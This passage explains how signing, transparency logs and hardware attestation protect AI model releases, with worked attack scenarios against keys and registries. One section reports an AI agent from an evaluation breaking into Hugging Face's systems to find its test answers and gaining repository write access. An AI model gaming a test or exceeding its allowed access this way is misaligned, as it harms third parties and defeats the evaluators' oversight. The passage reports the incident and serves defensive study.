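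2. **Temporary key pair.** The program generates a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$ in memory. It signs her account name with $sk$ to prove that it has the private key.
3. **Certificate.** The program sends the token, $pk$ and the proof to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that connects $pk$ with her account and the provider. It also records the certificate in a public log. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
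4. **Signature.** The program signs the manifest with $sk$.
5. **Log entry.** The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor returns a signed timestamp and a proof that the log includes the entry.
6. **Deletion.** The program discards $sk$, which nobody will need again.

A training or build system can complete the same steps without a person. A platform that runs automated jobs, such as GitHub Actions, issues the token, and the certificate identifies the job instead of an email account.

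The hospital may check the signature years after the certificate has expired. It therefore checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing:

$$t_{\text{issued}} \le t_{\text{logged}} \le t_{\text{expired}}.$$

Suppose Fulcio issued the certificate at 14:00, it expired at 14:10, and Rekor logged the signature at 14:02. The hospital accepts the signature, whether it checks the next day or in 2036. If a thief somehow recovered the private key from the computer's memory at 15:00, any new signature would have a log time after 14:10, and the hospital would reject it. To get a new signature accepted, the thief would also have to make Rekor record a false time, which Sigstore says an attacker in control of Rekor could do.

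So the publisher has to protect the signing key for minutes instead of years, but the account for as long as verifiers accept it. The table compares this with the other designs, and its Sigstore entries follow Sigstore's own threat analysis.

| Design | What the attacker compromises | Whose records the attacker can forge | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned key | The publisher's private key | That publisher's | The publisher, if it comes across a forgery |
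| Long-lived certificate | The publisher's private key | That publisher's | The publisher, if it comes across a forgery |
| Long-lived certificate | The certificate authority | Any publisher's | The authority, or publishers if it logs its certificates publicly |
| Sigstore | The publisher's login account | That publisher's | The publisher, if it watches the logs |
| Sigstore | The login provider | Anyone's with an account there | Account owners who watch the logs |
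| Sigstore | Fulcio | Any publisher's | Publishers who watch the logs |
| Sigstore | Enough of the root keys | Any publisher's | Possibly people who monitor the logs |

Identity-based signing is well established for conventional software but remains optional for models. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists three software repositories that have adopted signed statements of this kind: Homebrew in May 2024, the Python Package Index in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025.

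### How verifiers obtain and replace the root

To check a Sigstore signature, the hospital's program needs Fulcio's certificate and the public keys of the logs. Sigstore occasionally has to replace these, and would have to do so quickly if someone broke into Fulcio. It distributes them through The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for delivering software updates safely even if an attacker has obtained some of the signing keys.

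TUF divides the signing work into roles. The most powerful is the root role, whose keyholders sign a small root file that lists the public keys for every role, how many of each role's keys must sign, and when the file expires. The targets role signs a list of the files that users should accept, which for Sigstore includes Fulcio's certificate. The timestamp and snapshot roles keep users' information current.

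The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* allow only the timestamp and snapshot roles to use online keys, which a server can use automatically. The root and targets keys have to stay offline, for instance on a hardware device in a drawer, so an intruder on the server can't use them. The Update Framework also requires support for threshold signatures. With a threshold of three, a root file is valid only if it has valid signatures from at least three of the listed keys.

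The first root file has to reach the verifier in some other way, usually as part of the verification software. In 2021, Sigstore asked the public to copy its first root file and post the digest as widely as possible, so that a user who received a different file could notice. Under Petrov's instructions, users download the first root file from the same internal server that later supplies the updates. This may be acceptable on a company network, but an attacker who controlled the server during that first download could supply a false root.

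Later root files have to follow from the one before. Let $K_n$ be the set of root keys listed in version $n$, and $t_n$ the threshold. If the keys in set $S$ have signed version $n+1$, the verifier accepts it only if

$$|S \cap K_n| \ge t_n \quad \text{and} \quad |S \cap K_{n+1}| \ge t_{n+1}.$$

The first condition means that enough old keyholders approved the change. The second means that enough new keyholders can use their keys, which prevents a switch to keys that nobody has. A verifier that is several versions behind repeats the check for each version in turn.

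Old root keys remain a danger to a verifier that starts from an old root file. In *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, a discussion on TUF's mailing list, one contributor points out that old keys have often turned out to be weak or been exposed by accident. Someone who obtained three keys from version 1 of the root file could produce a false version 2, and a verifier that started from version 1 would accept it. New copies of the verification software should therefore include a recent root file.

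Web certificate authorities replace their roots more slowly. Let's Encrypt's *New "Y" Root and Intermediate Hierarchy* announced two new roots, which the authority had also signed with its existing roots so that older browsers could trace the new roots back to ones they already trusted. Let's Encrypt still had to submit the new roots to browser and operating system makers for approval, which it expected to begin doing over several months. TUF needs no such approval, because the verifier's software can fetch and check the new root file itself.

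This works only if the software is compatible. When Sigstore announced a new root file, most of its current clients could update automatically. People with version 1 of Cosign, Sigstore's main signing tool, had to install a newer release, and the Rust client did not yet support the latest TUF specification.

### A three-of-five threshold under loss and theft

Suppose version 7 of a root file lists five keys, A to E, with a threshold of three.

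Suppose the holder of key A loses the device that stores it. B, C and D sign version 8, which lists a new key F in place of A. These three keys appear in both versions, so they satisfy both conditions, and users notice nothing. If the holders delay replacing A and two more devices fail, only two keys remain, too few to sign a new root file. Verifiers can use version 7 until it expires, and then need a new root through a software update.

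If a thief takes the devices that hold A and B and can use both keys, two signatures are still not enough to change anything. C, D and E can sign a version 8 that removes A and B, but all three now have to be available, so one keyholder on a long trip could delay the repair. Verifiers that have not yet received version 8 still count the stolen keys, so the thief needs only one more key to deceive them.

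A thief who steals keys A, B and C can write a false version 8 of the root file that lists a single new key, X, with a threshold of one. Signatures from A, B and C satisfy the old threshold, and one from X satisfies the new one. Any verifier that receives this file will stop recognising D and E, and the thief can then name a false Fulcio certificate authority and forge records for every publisher. The thief still has to get the file to verifiers, for instance by controlling the update server or the victim's network connection. The honest keyholders can't repair this through TUF, so they have to persuade users to install software with a new root.

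A threshold of $t$ out of $n$ keys tolerates $t-1$ thefts and $n-t$ losses. A three-of-five threshold tolerates two of each, while a two-of-five threshold tolerates three losses but only one theft.

If each key has an independent 5% chance of theft in a given year, the probability that a thief obtains at least three is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012,$$

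or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The 5% is invented, and independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The keyholders may all use the same type of device, and one flaw can affect every copy.

The Sigstore developer jku, in *[root v12] yubikey updates*, reported that a flaw disclosed in 2024 probably affected some or all of the YubiKeys, small hardware security devices, that held Sigstore's root keys. An attacker with the device, its PIN and special equipment could copy a key from it. The developer judged that the keys needed replacing, but not urgently. Replacing three or more at once would have required signatures from both old and new keys, which Sigstore's software probably did not yet fully support. One option was therefore to replace fewer than three at a time.

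### Who holds Sigstore's root keys?

Sigstore created its root keys on 18 June 2021 in a ceremony that it planned to stream live. The five keyholders were Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway of Red Hat, Marina Moore of New York University, Santiago Torres-Arias of Purdue University and Dan Lorenc of Google. Spreading the keys across several employers makes it harder for one company, or a court with power over one company, to control three of the five keys.

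The basic arrangement was still in place in May 2024, when Sigstore's root-signing instructions specified five keyholders with one YubiKey each and a default threshold of three signatures for both the root and targets roles. Sigstore expects keyholders to be available for two or three scheduled signings a year and for emergencies, and to review each change before they sign. The current root file is public, so anyone can check which keys and threshold are in force.

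Sigstore's keyholders have changed more slowly than planned. In 2021, Sigstore intended them to serve for about a year and a half on average, but Sigstore (2024) records sign-offs from four of the original five at a signing event in March 2024. By then Callaway was using a Google address and Lorenc one from the security company Chainguard. A group of keyholders chosen to represent different employers can therefore lose that diversity when people change jobs, even if the keys stay the same.

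Other organisations accept more risk. In June 2026, a Thomson Reuters (2026) status page for one of its TUF repositories showed a single signer for both the root and targets roles, with a threshold of one. In that case, TUF's format does not protect against a stolen or lost key. The mailing-list contributor's impression is that most organisations have about five root keys and require two or three signatures.

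### Does identity-based signing move trust to login providers?

Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof that someone owns an account. Critics of identity-based signing can fairly object that this shifts trust to Google, Microsoft or GitHub. A laboratory that once kept a signing key in a safe now also depends on its provider's staff, security and password recovery process. A break-in at one large provider could affect thousands of publishers.

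Sigstore describes login providers as highly trusted and leaves the recovery of stolen accounts to them. It recommends two-factor authentication but cannot check through OIDC whether a publisher has turned it on. Someone can also gain control of an account without stealing it. If a laboratory closes and its domain expires, a new owner of the domain might be able to log in under the old email address and sign as the laboratory. Hospitals with that address in their policy would accept the signature, much as users of abandoned Hugging Face names received a stranger's model.

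Sigstore addresses this problem by making misuse visible. Fulcio must record every certificate in a public log, and verifiers must reject any certificate that is not in it. An attacker therefore can't get a forged signature accepted without leaving a public record under the stolen identity, whereas someone who steals a pinned key can sign without leaving one.

In the invented example, the laboratory could have learned of the forgery on 12 June from automatic alerts for its account name. That was eight days before it discovered the takeover, and early enough to warn the hospital before the installation on 15 June. A hospital that installed the model within minutes of its release would have had no warning. Sigstore's *Security model* for the whole service makes clear that Fulcio does not monitor the log for publishers, so a laboratory that never checks the log gets little from it except better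 evidence after a forgery.

For most small publishers, the exchange still seems worthwhile. The access tokens that Lanyado found show how easily developers leak long-lived secrets, and there is little reason to expect them to protect signing keys any better. A temporary key is useless to anyone who finds it a day later. The case for temporary keys is weaker for a large laboratory with secure hardware and staff to manage it. Such a laboratory could pin a key and log its use, or run its own login provider and copy of Sigstore, as Petrov did. The second option needs care, because one root server that he tested generated new root keys every time it restarted.

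Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a model hub could act as the login provider, since publishers already log in there to upload. This would make signing almost effortless and might do more for adoption than any other change. However, an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could then both alter a model and obtain a valid certificate in its publisher's name. With a separate login provider, the intruder would also have to compromise that provider or the publisher's account there. If the hub fills both roles, only the public log would reveal the forgery, and only if the log's operator had not removed or hidden the entry.

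## How can users detect a registry that alters or hides records?

Suppose the attacker in the invented example also controls the registry that logs the laboratory's signatures. The registry's key is genuine, so everything it sends has a valid signature. It can show the hospital the record for the tampered version 1.1 but leave that record out when the laboratory searches for its own name. Once the hospital has installed the model, the registry can delete the record so that investigators won't find it. None of the checks described so far would reveal this, because a signature on one record contains no information about what else the registry holds or what it shows to other people.

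A registry can keep its records in a transparency log, a public, append-only list designed so that an operator who deletes or changes an entry can't hide the change from people who compare one short digest of the list. Comparing full copies would also reveal any difference, but that is impractical for a list with millions of entries that grows all day.

### The Merkle tree

The digest comes from a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s. Take a log with four records, $e_1$ to $e_4$. The registry hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest is left:

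$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, e_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$

$$R_4 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark whether the input is a record or a pair of digests. Without them, someone could pass off $h_1 \,\|\, h_2$ as a record, much as the 96-byte file in the earlier hashing example could pass for a 2.5 GB one. The last digest, $R_4$, is the root of the tree, which is unrelated to a root of trust. The registry signs the root together with the number of records to produce a signed tree head. Changing any record changes the root, unless the registry can find a collision in $H$.

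**Inclusion proof.** The hospital has record $e_3$ and wants to know whether the log contains it. The registry sends two digests, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The hospital's program computes $h_3$ from the record, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and combines that with $h_{12}$ to get $R_4$. If the result matches the root in the signed tree head, the record is in the log. If the registry had left $e_3$ out, it would have to find digests that lead from $e_3$ to a root computed without it, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

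**Consistency proof.** Suppose the hospital saved the tree head when the log had only three records. Its root was

$$R_3 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_3).$$

The registry has since added $e_4$ and has to show that it did not change the first three records. It sends $h_{12}$, $h_3$ and $h_4$. The hospital's program computes $R_3$ from the first two and compares it with the saved root, then computes $R_4$ from all three and compares it with the new root. If the registry had altered $e_2$ in the meantime, $h_{12}$ would have changed, and no set of digests would give both roots.

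These proofs stay small because doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree, and each level adds one digest to the proof. A log of $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ records has 21 levels below the root, so an inclusion proof contains 21 digests of 32 bytes, or 672 bytes. A list of all the record digests would take about 67 MB. For a log with a billion records, an inclusion proof contains 30 digests, or 960 bytes. Consistency proofs are at most one digest longer.

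A proof that a record is absent cannot be as short, because the log keeps records in order of arrival and a publisher's records could be anywhere in it. The laboratory has to read every entry, or rely on someone who does, to be certain that nobody has signed in its name.

### Split views

The registry can defeat both proofs by keeping two logs. In the invented example it might show the following.

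| Position | Log shown to the hospital | Log shown to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory's version 1.0 | The laboratory's version 1.0 |
| 2 | Another publisher's model | Another publisher's model |
| 3 | The tampered version 1.1 | An unrelated record |
| 4 | A third publisher's model | A third publisher's model |

This is called a split view. Each log has a correctly computed root and a signed tree head. The hospital gets a valid inclusion proof for version 1.1, while the laboratory reads its whole log and finds nothing wrong. Both can also get valid consistency proofs as the logs grow.

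But the registry has now signed two different roots for a log of four records. Anyone who holds both tree heads can use the registry's public key to prove that it cheated. The registry also can never merge the two logs, because no consistency proof can connect the hospital's tree head to the laboratory's log. If it answers a single request from the wrong log, the consistency check fails, so it has to recognise each user reliably, for instance by account or network address, for as long as it wants to hide the split.

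The hospital and the laboratory, however, have no particular reason to compare tree heads. Two kinds of outside party do it for them.

A monitor is a program that downloads every new entry, checks that the old ones are still there and searches for names its owner cares about. Sigstore's threat model assumes that several monitors also exchange tree heads with one another, which may let them detect deletions and split views. According to the same analysis, an attacker who compromises the log and all the monitors would go unreported. Monitors send their findings to Sigstore's administrators, who check them by hand. This is sensible for handling false alarms but of little use if the administrators are the suspects. In that case, a monitor would do better to publish the two conflicting signed tree heads, since anyone can check them.

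A witness stores the last tree head it saw from each log. When a new one appears, it requests a consistency proof and signs the new tree head if the proof is valid. It doesn't read the records, so it needs very few resources. The verifier accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

How many is enough? Suppose the verifier requires signatures from $k$ of $n$ witnesses, and $f$ of the $n$ are dishonest. A dishonest witness will sign both views, but an honest one will sign only one. The two views need $2k$ signatures between them, and can get at most $2f + (n - f) = n + f$. A split view is therefore possible only if

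$$f \ge 2k - n.$$

A simple majority of witnesses gives almost no protection here. If three of five witnesses must sign, the registry needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting views of its records accepted. That witness signs both views, and the registry shows each view to two of the four honest witnesses, so each view gets three signatures. With a threshold of four, the registry needs three dishonest witnesses, but verification stops working if two witnesses are offline.

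Witnesses leave two problems unsolved. First, a registry can give the hospital an old tree head that lacks the newest records but that every witness properly signed when it was current. The hospital can limit this only by requiring a recent date. Second, witnesses will sign a log that contains a forgery. With working witnesses, the registry in the example has to put the tampered version 1.1 where the laboratory can see it, but the laboratory, or a monitor working for it, must still check the log to find it.

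### From DigiNotar to Certificate Transparency

In the 2011 DigiNotar breach, a user's report of a browser warning exposed a false certificate that the company had missed. The attackers issued more than 500 false certificates that summer, including one dated 10 July for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but it missed the Google one and told neither the public nor the browser makers about the breach. At the end of August, an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome, which had Google's keys pinned, was showing a warning. The security firm Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate.

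For about seven weeks, Google could not have known that a certificate in its name existed, because DigiNotar did not have to show it to anyone. Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to close this gap and published the specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit each new certificate to several of its logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack evidence of logging. This requirement matters more than the cryptography, because an attacker would not log a false certificate if browsers accepted it unlogged.

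The evidence in Certificate Transparency is usually a signed promise by the log's operator to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically a day, rather than an inclusion proof. The browser normally accepts the promise and does not check later whether the operator kept it. Requiring promises from logs with different operators makes a broken promise less dangerous, because an attacker then needs several dishonest operators.

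Meiklejohn and colleagues emphasise that Certificate Transparency does not prevent false certificates or guarantee that logged certificates are genuine. The same limit applies to model records. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have logged it under their own account and obtained a valid inclusion proof.

### Rekor

Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Sigstore's origins to another breach, the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update that the company sent to its customers. Sigstore applies the idea of Certificate Transparency to software through Fulcio's certificate log and Rekor.

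Sigstore released Rekor version 2, the current version, for general use in October 2025 and kept version 1 online for older software. Version 2 stores the Merkle tree as static files, which are cheaper to serve and easy for monitors to copy. Two other changes affect security. Version 1 could answer a submission with a promise to add the entry, as a Certificate Transparency log does, while version 2 waits until the entry is in the tree and returns an inclusion proof. Version 2 also no longer supplies the time of signing, so the publisher's program gets a timestamp from a separate authority. An intruder who controlled Rekor would have to compromise that authority too in order to falsify the time.

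Version 2's tree head format can include witnesses' signatures, but at launch ordinary Sigstore software did not require any. Protection against split views therefore still depended mainly on monitors.

If someone breaks into Rekor, Sigstore can distribute a new log key through The Update Framework, the system it uses to replace its root keys. The old records are harder to repair. According to Sigstore, an intruder who controlled both a Rekor server and its monitors could change historical entries, and publishers might then have to sign everything again because nobody could trust the earlier timestamps. Publishers would avoid much of this work if a monitor kept its own copy of the log on a computer the intruder couldn't reach.

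For models, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers log every signature in Rekor, so that users can be sure they have the same version of a model as everyone else. The log cannot fully guarantee this by itself, because nothing in it limits a publisher to one entry per model version. An attacker with the laboratory's account could sign two different manifests, both labelled version 1.0, log both, and send one of them only to the hospital. Each would have a valid inclusion proof. An outsider reading the log would see that the laboratory had signed two things, but not that both were labelled version 1.0, because the entry for a signed model contains a digest of the signed statement and not the statement itself. Only the laboratory, which knows what it meant to sign, could recognise the extra entry.

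The guarantee therefore depends on the publisher's monitoring. Sigstore offers a free monitoring program, rekor-monitor, that can run as a scheduled job on GitHub and report entries under a given identity. Sigstore's threat model describes it as matching identities only in the type of log entry that most Sigstore tools create by default. Model signatures in a DSSE envelope go into Rekor as a different type. The description may well be out of date, but if it is still accurate, a laboratory that relied on rekor-monitor could miss the entries it was watching for. The laboratory can test this by signing a harmless file as if it were a model and checking whether an alert arrives. It should also watch Fulcio's certificate log, where a forger's certificate appears whatever kind of file they sign.

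### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has been working on a general design for logs like Rekor, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Any organisation could run a log that follows this design, and any verifier could check the results.

In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, which might admit only issuers whose legal identity it has confirmed. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof signed by the service. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and a verifier can check both offline. The statement could be a signed manifest, a bill of materials, a test result or a later notice that withdraws one of these, so the design suits model records well.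 Meiklejohn and colleagues said they chose Sigstore partly because SCITT was immature and requires one signature format, COSE, whereas Sigstore is more flexible.

In May 2025, the SCITT project still described its work as unsuitable for production. By the end of that year, its architecture document had passed through the working group and was in the last stages of approval as an IETF standard. A standard settles the formats, but someone still has to run a service that model publishers use and verifiers recognise. None of the large model hubs appears to require SCITT receipts, so for models, SCITT is best regarded as a proposal with a mature specification.

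The registration policy also gives a service a new way to hide records, because the service can abuse its power to refuse statements. For example, it could refuse a critical test result about its owner's model. The refused statement never enters the tree, so users can't detect the omission by checking proofs. The issuer can complain publicly or register the statement with another service, which is one argument for having several services.

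### Blockchain registries

A blockchain guards against a dishonest operator by replacing the single operator with many computers, called nodes. Each node keeps a copy of the list, and the nodes use a consensus protocol to agree on the next entry. An attacker would then have to corrupt a large share of the nodes to create a split view. In a common family of protocols for known participants, $n$ nodes tolerate $f$ dishonest ones if $n \ge 3f + 1$, so four nodes tolerate one.

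By the formula above, four witnesses with a threshold of three also tolerate one dishonest member, so a blockchain of this kind protects against split views no better than an ordinary log with witnesses. Consensus does prevent a single node from refusing a record that the others accept, and it keeps the registry online if one member shuts down. The nodes can also enforce rules about the content, such as allowing only the key that registered a model's name to add new versions under it. This would stop the duplicate version 1.0 in the Rekor example, unless the attacker had stolen that key. But if the publisher loses the key, there may be no login provider to restore access, and the publisher might never be able to add another version under that name.

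Every node in a blockchain has to store and process every record. On a public blockchain, publishers also pay a fee for each entry and wait for the network to settle it. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and recipients of large payments usually wait for six blocks, or about an hour. That delay would hardly matter for a model release, but it would matter for a warning about a model. A private blockchain can settle entries in seconds, but users then have to trust its members, who may be business partners, not to collude.

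Most people read a blockchain through a website or hosted service instead of running their own node, and that service can give a false answer as easily as any other registry. Users can protect themselves by checking Merkle proofs against block headers from several sources, much as they would with a transparency log.

An ordinary log can instead publish its signed tree head on a blockchain at regular intervals, which is cheaper. One 32-byte root covers all two million records, so an hourly entry costs the same whether the log has ten new records or ten thousand. To show different users different versions of the log, a registry would have to publish two roots on the blockchain, where everyone could see them.

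Recording a model's digest on a blockchain makes the record very hard to alter, but no consensus protocol can ensure that the record was true to begin with. The nodes agree only that someone submitted certain bytes before a certain time. They don't examine the model, so they would accept the digest of a model with a backdoor as readily as any other. Descriptions of "trusted" or "verified" models on a blockchain often blur this distinction.

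### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, an AI agent from an evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. A transparency log should help users determine whether anyone altered the models on the hub.

Hugging Face said in its first statement that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified that its own container images and software packages were clean. It published a technical report on 27 July. According to the report's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the evaluation's test problems, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications that users host on the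 hub).

Hugging Face supported these findings with two different kinds of evidence. For its own software, it compared the digests of published images and packages with their expected values, and they matched, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze. A match is convincing regardless of what the intruder did, as long as the expected digests came from somewhere the intruder could not reach.

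The summary's account of customers' models is based on a reconstruction of events. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, mostly from logs the agent had left on another company's server, and matched them with records from its own platform. This is good evidence about the recovered actions, but it can't rule out an action that left no trace in either place. The summary doesn't describe any comparison of the hosted model files with digests from before the intrusion.

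The distinction matters because the agent did obtain permission to write to some of the company's source-code repositories, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to them. A blog analysis, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly calls such findings limited, since the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agent lacked the access to create one. Noze adds that the technical report, though detailed, is the victim's own account and not an independent analysis.

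Hugging Face believes that the agent was seeking the answers to its test and was not targeting anyone's models. This is probably correct, and everything in the published timeline fits it. But it is reassuring only about this intruder. Someone who had broken in to plant a backdoor would have had good reason to hide the change.

Users could have checked for themselves whether files had been altered if they had a publisher's signature made outside the hub, or had kept a copy of the files or their digests from before 11 July, when the agent entered the hub's production systems. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 digest beside each large file, but looking it up after the intrusion would have proved little, because an intruder able to replace a file might also have been able to replace the digest on the page.

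Hugging Face stores models in Git, a version-control system in which each saved state, or commit, has an ID computed from its files and the previous commit's ID. For large files, Git stores a small pointer that contains the file's SHA-256 digest. A user who has saved a commit ID and later downloads that commit with Git and its large-file extension therefore gets the original bytes or an error. The IDs normally use SHA-1. Attackers can create two files with the same SHA-1 hash, but replacing an existing file would require a different file that matches its hash (a second preimage), and nobody has come close to finding one.

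Git's history resembles a transparency log in that each commit builds on the last, but it lacks the parts needed to detect a dishonest hub. Publishers may rewrite their own history, so a break in the chain does not prove wrongdoing, and no witnesses compare what the hub shows to different users. Someone who first downloaded a model on 14 July, with no signature and no earlier commit ID, had nothing to check it against.

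Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but did not suggest a way to check the models they had downloaded. Most models on the hub had no independent record that users could have checked them against. If the hub had been adding the digest of every new commit to a log with outside witnesses, users could have used a tree head from before the intrusion to confirm that the older entries were intact. Any later change to a model would have required a new entry, and the model's publisher could have said within minutes whether the change was genuine.

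## What does a correctly signed record leave unproven?

Suppose every safeguard described so far works. The laboratory's signature on version 1.0 is genuine, an honest log contains the record, and the laboratory watches that log for forgeries. The hospital can be confident that it has the files the laboratory released. But it still has only the laboratory's word for how the laboratory made the model and how well the model works.

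CoSAI divides the claims in signed records into three kinds, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states something else about the model, such as a test score. The table applies all three to a hypothetical model that sorts patients by urgency.

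| Kind of claim | Example | What the signature proves | What rests on the laboratory's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has digest D | The laboratory signed D, and the hospital can check that its files match | That these are the files the laboratory meant to release |
| Provenance | The laboratory trained the model on dataset S with program P | The laboratory made this statement | That it used S and P, and nothing else |
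| Property | The model scored 91% on test T | The laboratory made this statement | That it ran T on these files and reported the true score |

The hospital can check an integrity claim by itself. If the laboratory has published the test behind a property claim, the hospital can sometimes check that too by running the test on its own copy of the model. Provenance claims are the hardest to check. The training data may be confidential, and repeating the training may cost millions of dollars. Even an exact repeat usually gives slightly different weights, because parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding errors. The new digest would then not match the old one, even if the laboratory had told the truth.

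CoSAI's remedy is to trust a signer less after a false claim. This works for a false test score, which other people may well discover, but a false statement about training data might never be discovered. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That goes much too far, because a signature can show that an outsider altered a model, but it can equally show that the laboratory released a faulty one.

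Most signed models have only an integrity claim. When CoSAI published its guide in September 2025, support for signed provenance was still a goal for future releases of the OMS software.

### AIBoMGen: a training platform that writes the record

The hospital would depend less on the laboratory's word if someone else had watched the training and written the record. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype of a training platform for this purpose. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs, which are passes through the data. The platform then does the rest:

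1. It trains the model with a fixed program in an isolated container.
2. It records the software environment, the settings and the results.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and lists the digests in a signed in-toto statement.
4. It writes a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format and signs that too.

The developer never has the signing key, so they can't train on one dataset and name another in the record. The platform is now "Identity A" in the provenance claim and becomes the root of trust. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

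The design works only if developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could feed false information into the record. This is a severe restriction. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images in TensorFlow, so nobody could train a large language model on it. Its designers present it as a reference design, not a production-ready service.

They tested it on a single computer with a consumer graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX 3060) and 32 GB of memory.

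| Epochs | Training (s) | Creating the record (s) | Record's share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 | 2.9% |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 | 0.2% |

The time to create the record stays constant because the platform hashes the same files however long the training lasts. Vandendriessche and colleagues do not name the dataset behind these timings, but the files were probably small. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 32 minutes to hash Llama-3.1-405B. That is still a tiny fraction of the time needed to train such a model, so the overhead is probably negligible for larger models too.

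The platform doesn't check whether the data it receives is trustworthy, so if a developer uploads a poisoned dataset in a valid format, the platform trains on it and correctly records its digest. An attacker could also train a malicious model elsewhere, upload it as the starting model and run one more epoch on harmless data. The record would correctly list the starting model's digest, but the hospital would learn nothing about that model's history, because the platform doesn't yet link one record to the next.

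Users also have to trust whoever operates the platform. A single key pair signs every record, and an intruder who escaped from the container or stole the key could write false ones.

### How a trusted execution environment proves what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from the owner of the machine, which reduces the need to trust the operator. It can prove to someone elsewhere what it ran, a process called remote attestation. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses remote attestation to support claims about large language models. Its prototype runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

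Suppose the laboratory wants to prove its 91% test score without giving the hospital the model. The proof takes five steps:

1. **Measurement.** When the operator starts the virtual machine, Intel's TDX software hashes its contents, including the test program. This digest, $m$, is the measurement. The operator can choose which program to load but can't change the measurement that results.
2. **The test.** The program hashes the model, the tokenizer and the test questions as it loads them. It then runs the test and hashes the score.
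3. **Signed quote.** The processor writes a report containing $m$ and the digests from the test, and protects it with a secret key that software can't read. A separate program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks that nobody has altered the report and signs its contents. The signed result is called a quote.
4. **Certificate chain.** The hospital checks the signature on the quote. The signing key has a certificate from a key unique to that processor, which has a certificate from an Intel authority, which traces back to Intel's root certificate. The H100 supplies its own evidence, which traces back to NVIDIA.
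5. **Comparison with expected values.** The hospital compares $m$ with the measurement it expects for an honest test program. It compares the versions of Intel's and NVIDIA's software with values those companies supply, and the digest of the test questions with the published one.

In simplified form, the quote is

$$Q = \mathrm{Sign}(ak,\; m \,\|\, m_{\text{TDX}} \,\|\, op \,\|\, c \,\|\, d_{\text{in}} \,\|\, d_{\text{out}}),$$

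where $ak$ is the attestation key, $m_{\text{TDX}}$ is the measurement of Intel's own software, $op$ is the name of the operation, and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the digests of the inputs and outputs. The value $c$ is a challenge chosen by whoever requested the test. If the challenge is fresh, the laboratory can't pass off an old quote as a new one.

A program that printed "91%" without running any test would also have a measurement, and the processor would sign a valid quote for it. The hospital therefore has to know which measurement belongs to a program that runs the test and reports the actual result. To find out, it has to read the source code, build the program and compute the expected measurement itself, or trust someone else to do so.

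### Atlas: provenance records with hardware attestation

A quote covers one operation on one machine, but a model's history usually involves many. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that links them. The three researchers work at Intel, whose TDX technology the prototype uses.

In Atlas, a monitoring program runs beside each stage of the work, such as preparing data or training. It hashes everything that enters and leaves the stage, adds the TEE's evidence about the software, and signs the whole record with a key generated in the TEE. The record also contains a digest of each input's own record. If $A_1$ is the record for a cleaned dataset and $A_2$ the record for a model trained on it, then $A_2$ contains $H(A_1)$, so nobody can later substitute a different history for the dataset without breaking the link.

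A modified version of Rekor stores the records, along with expected digests for the models and software, which Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values. A verifier first checks the signatures and golden values, then checks the hardware evidence, and then traces the chain back as far as its policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from creating the records. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive benchmarks. Both models are small by current standards, so the 8% figure is weak evidence about training that runs on thousands of GPUs.

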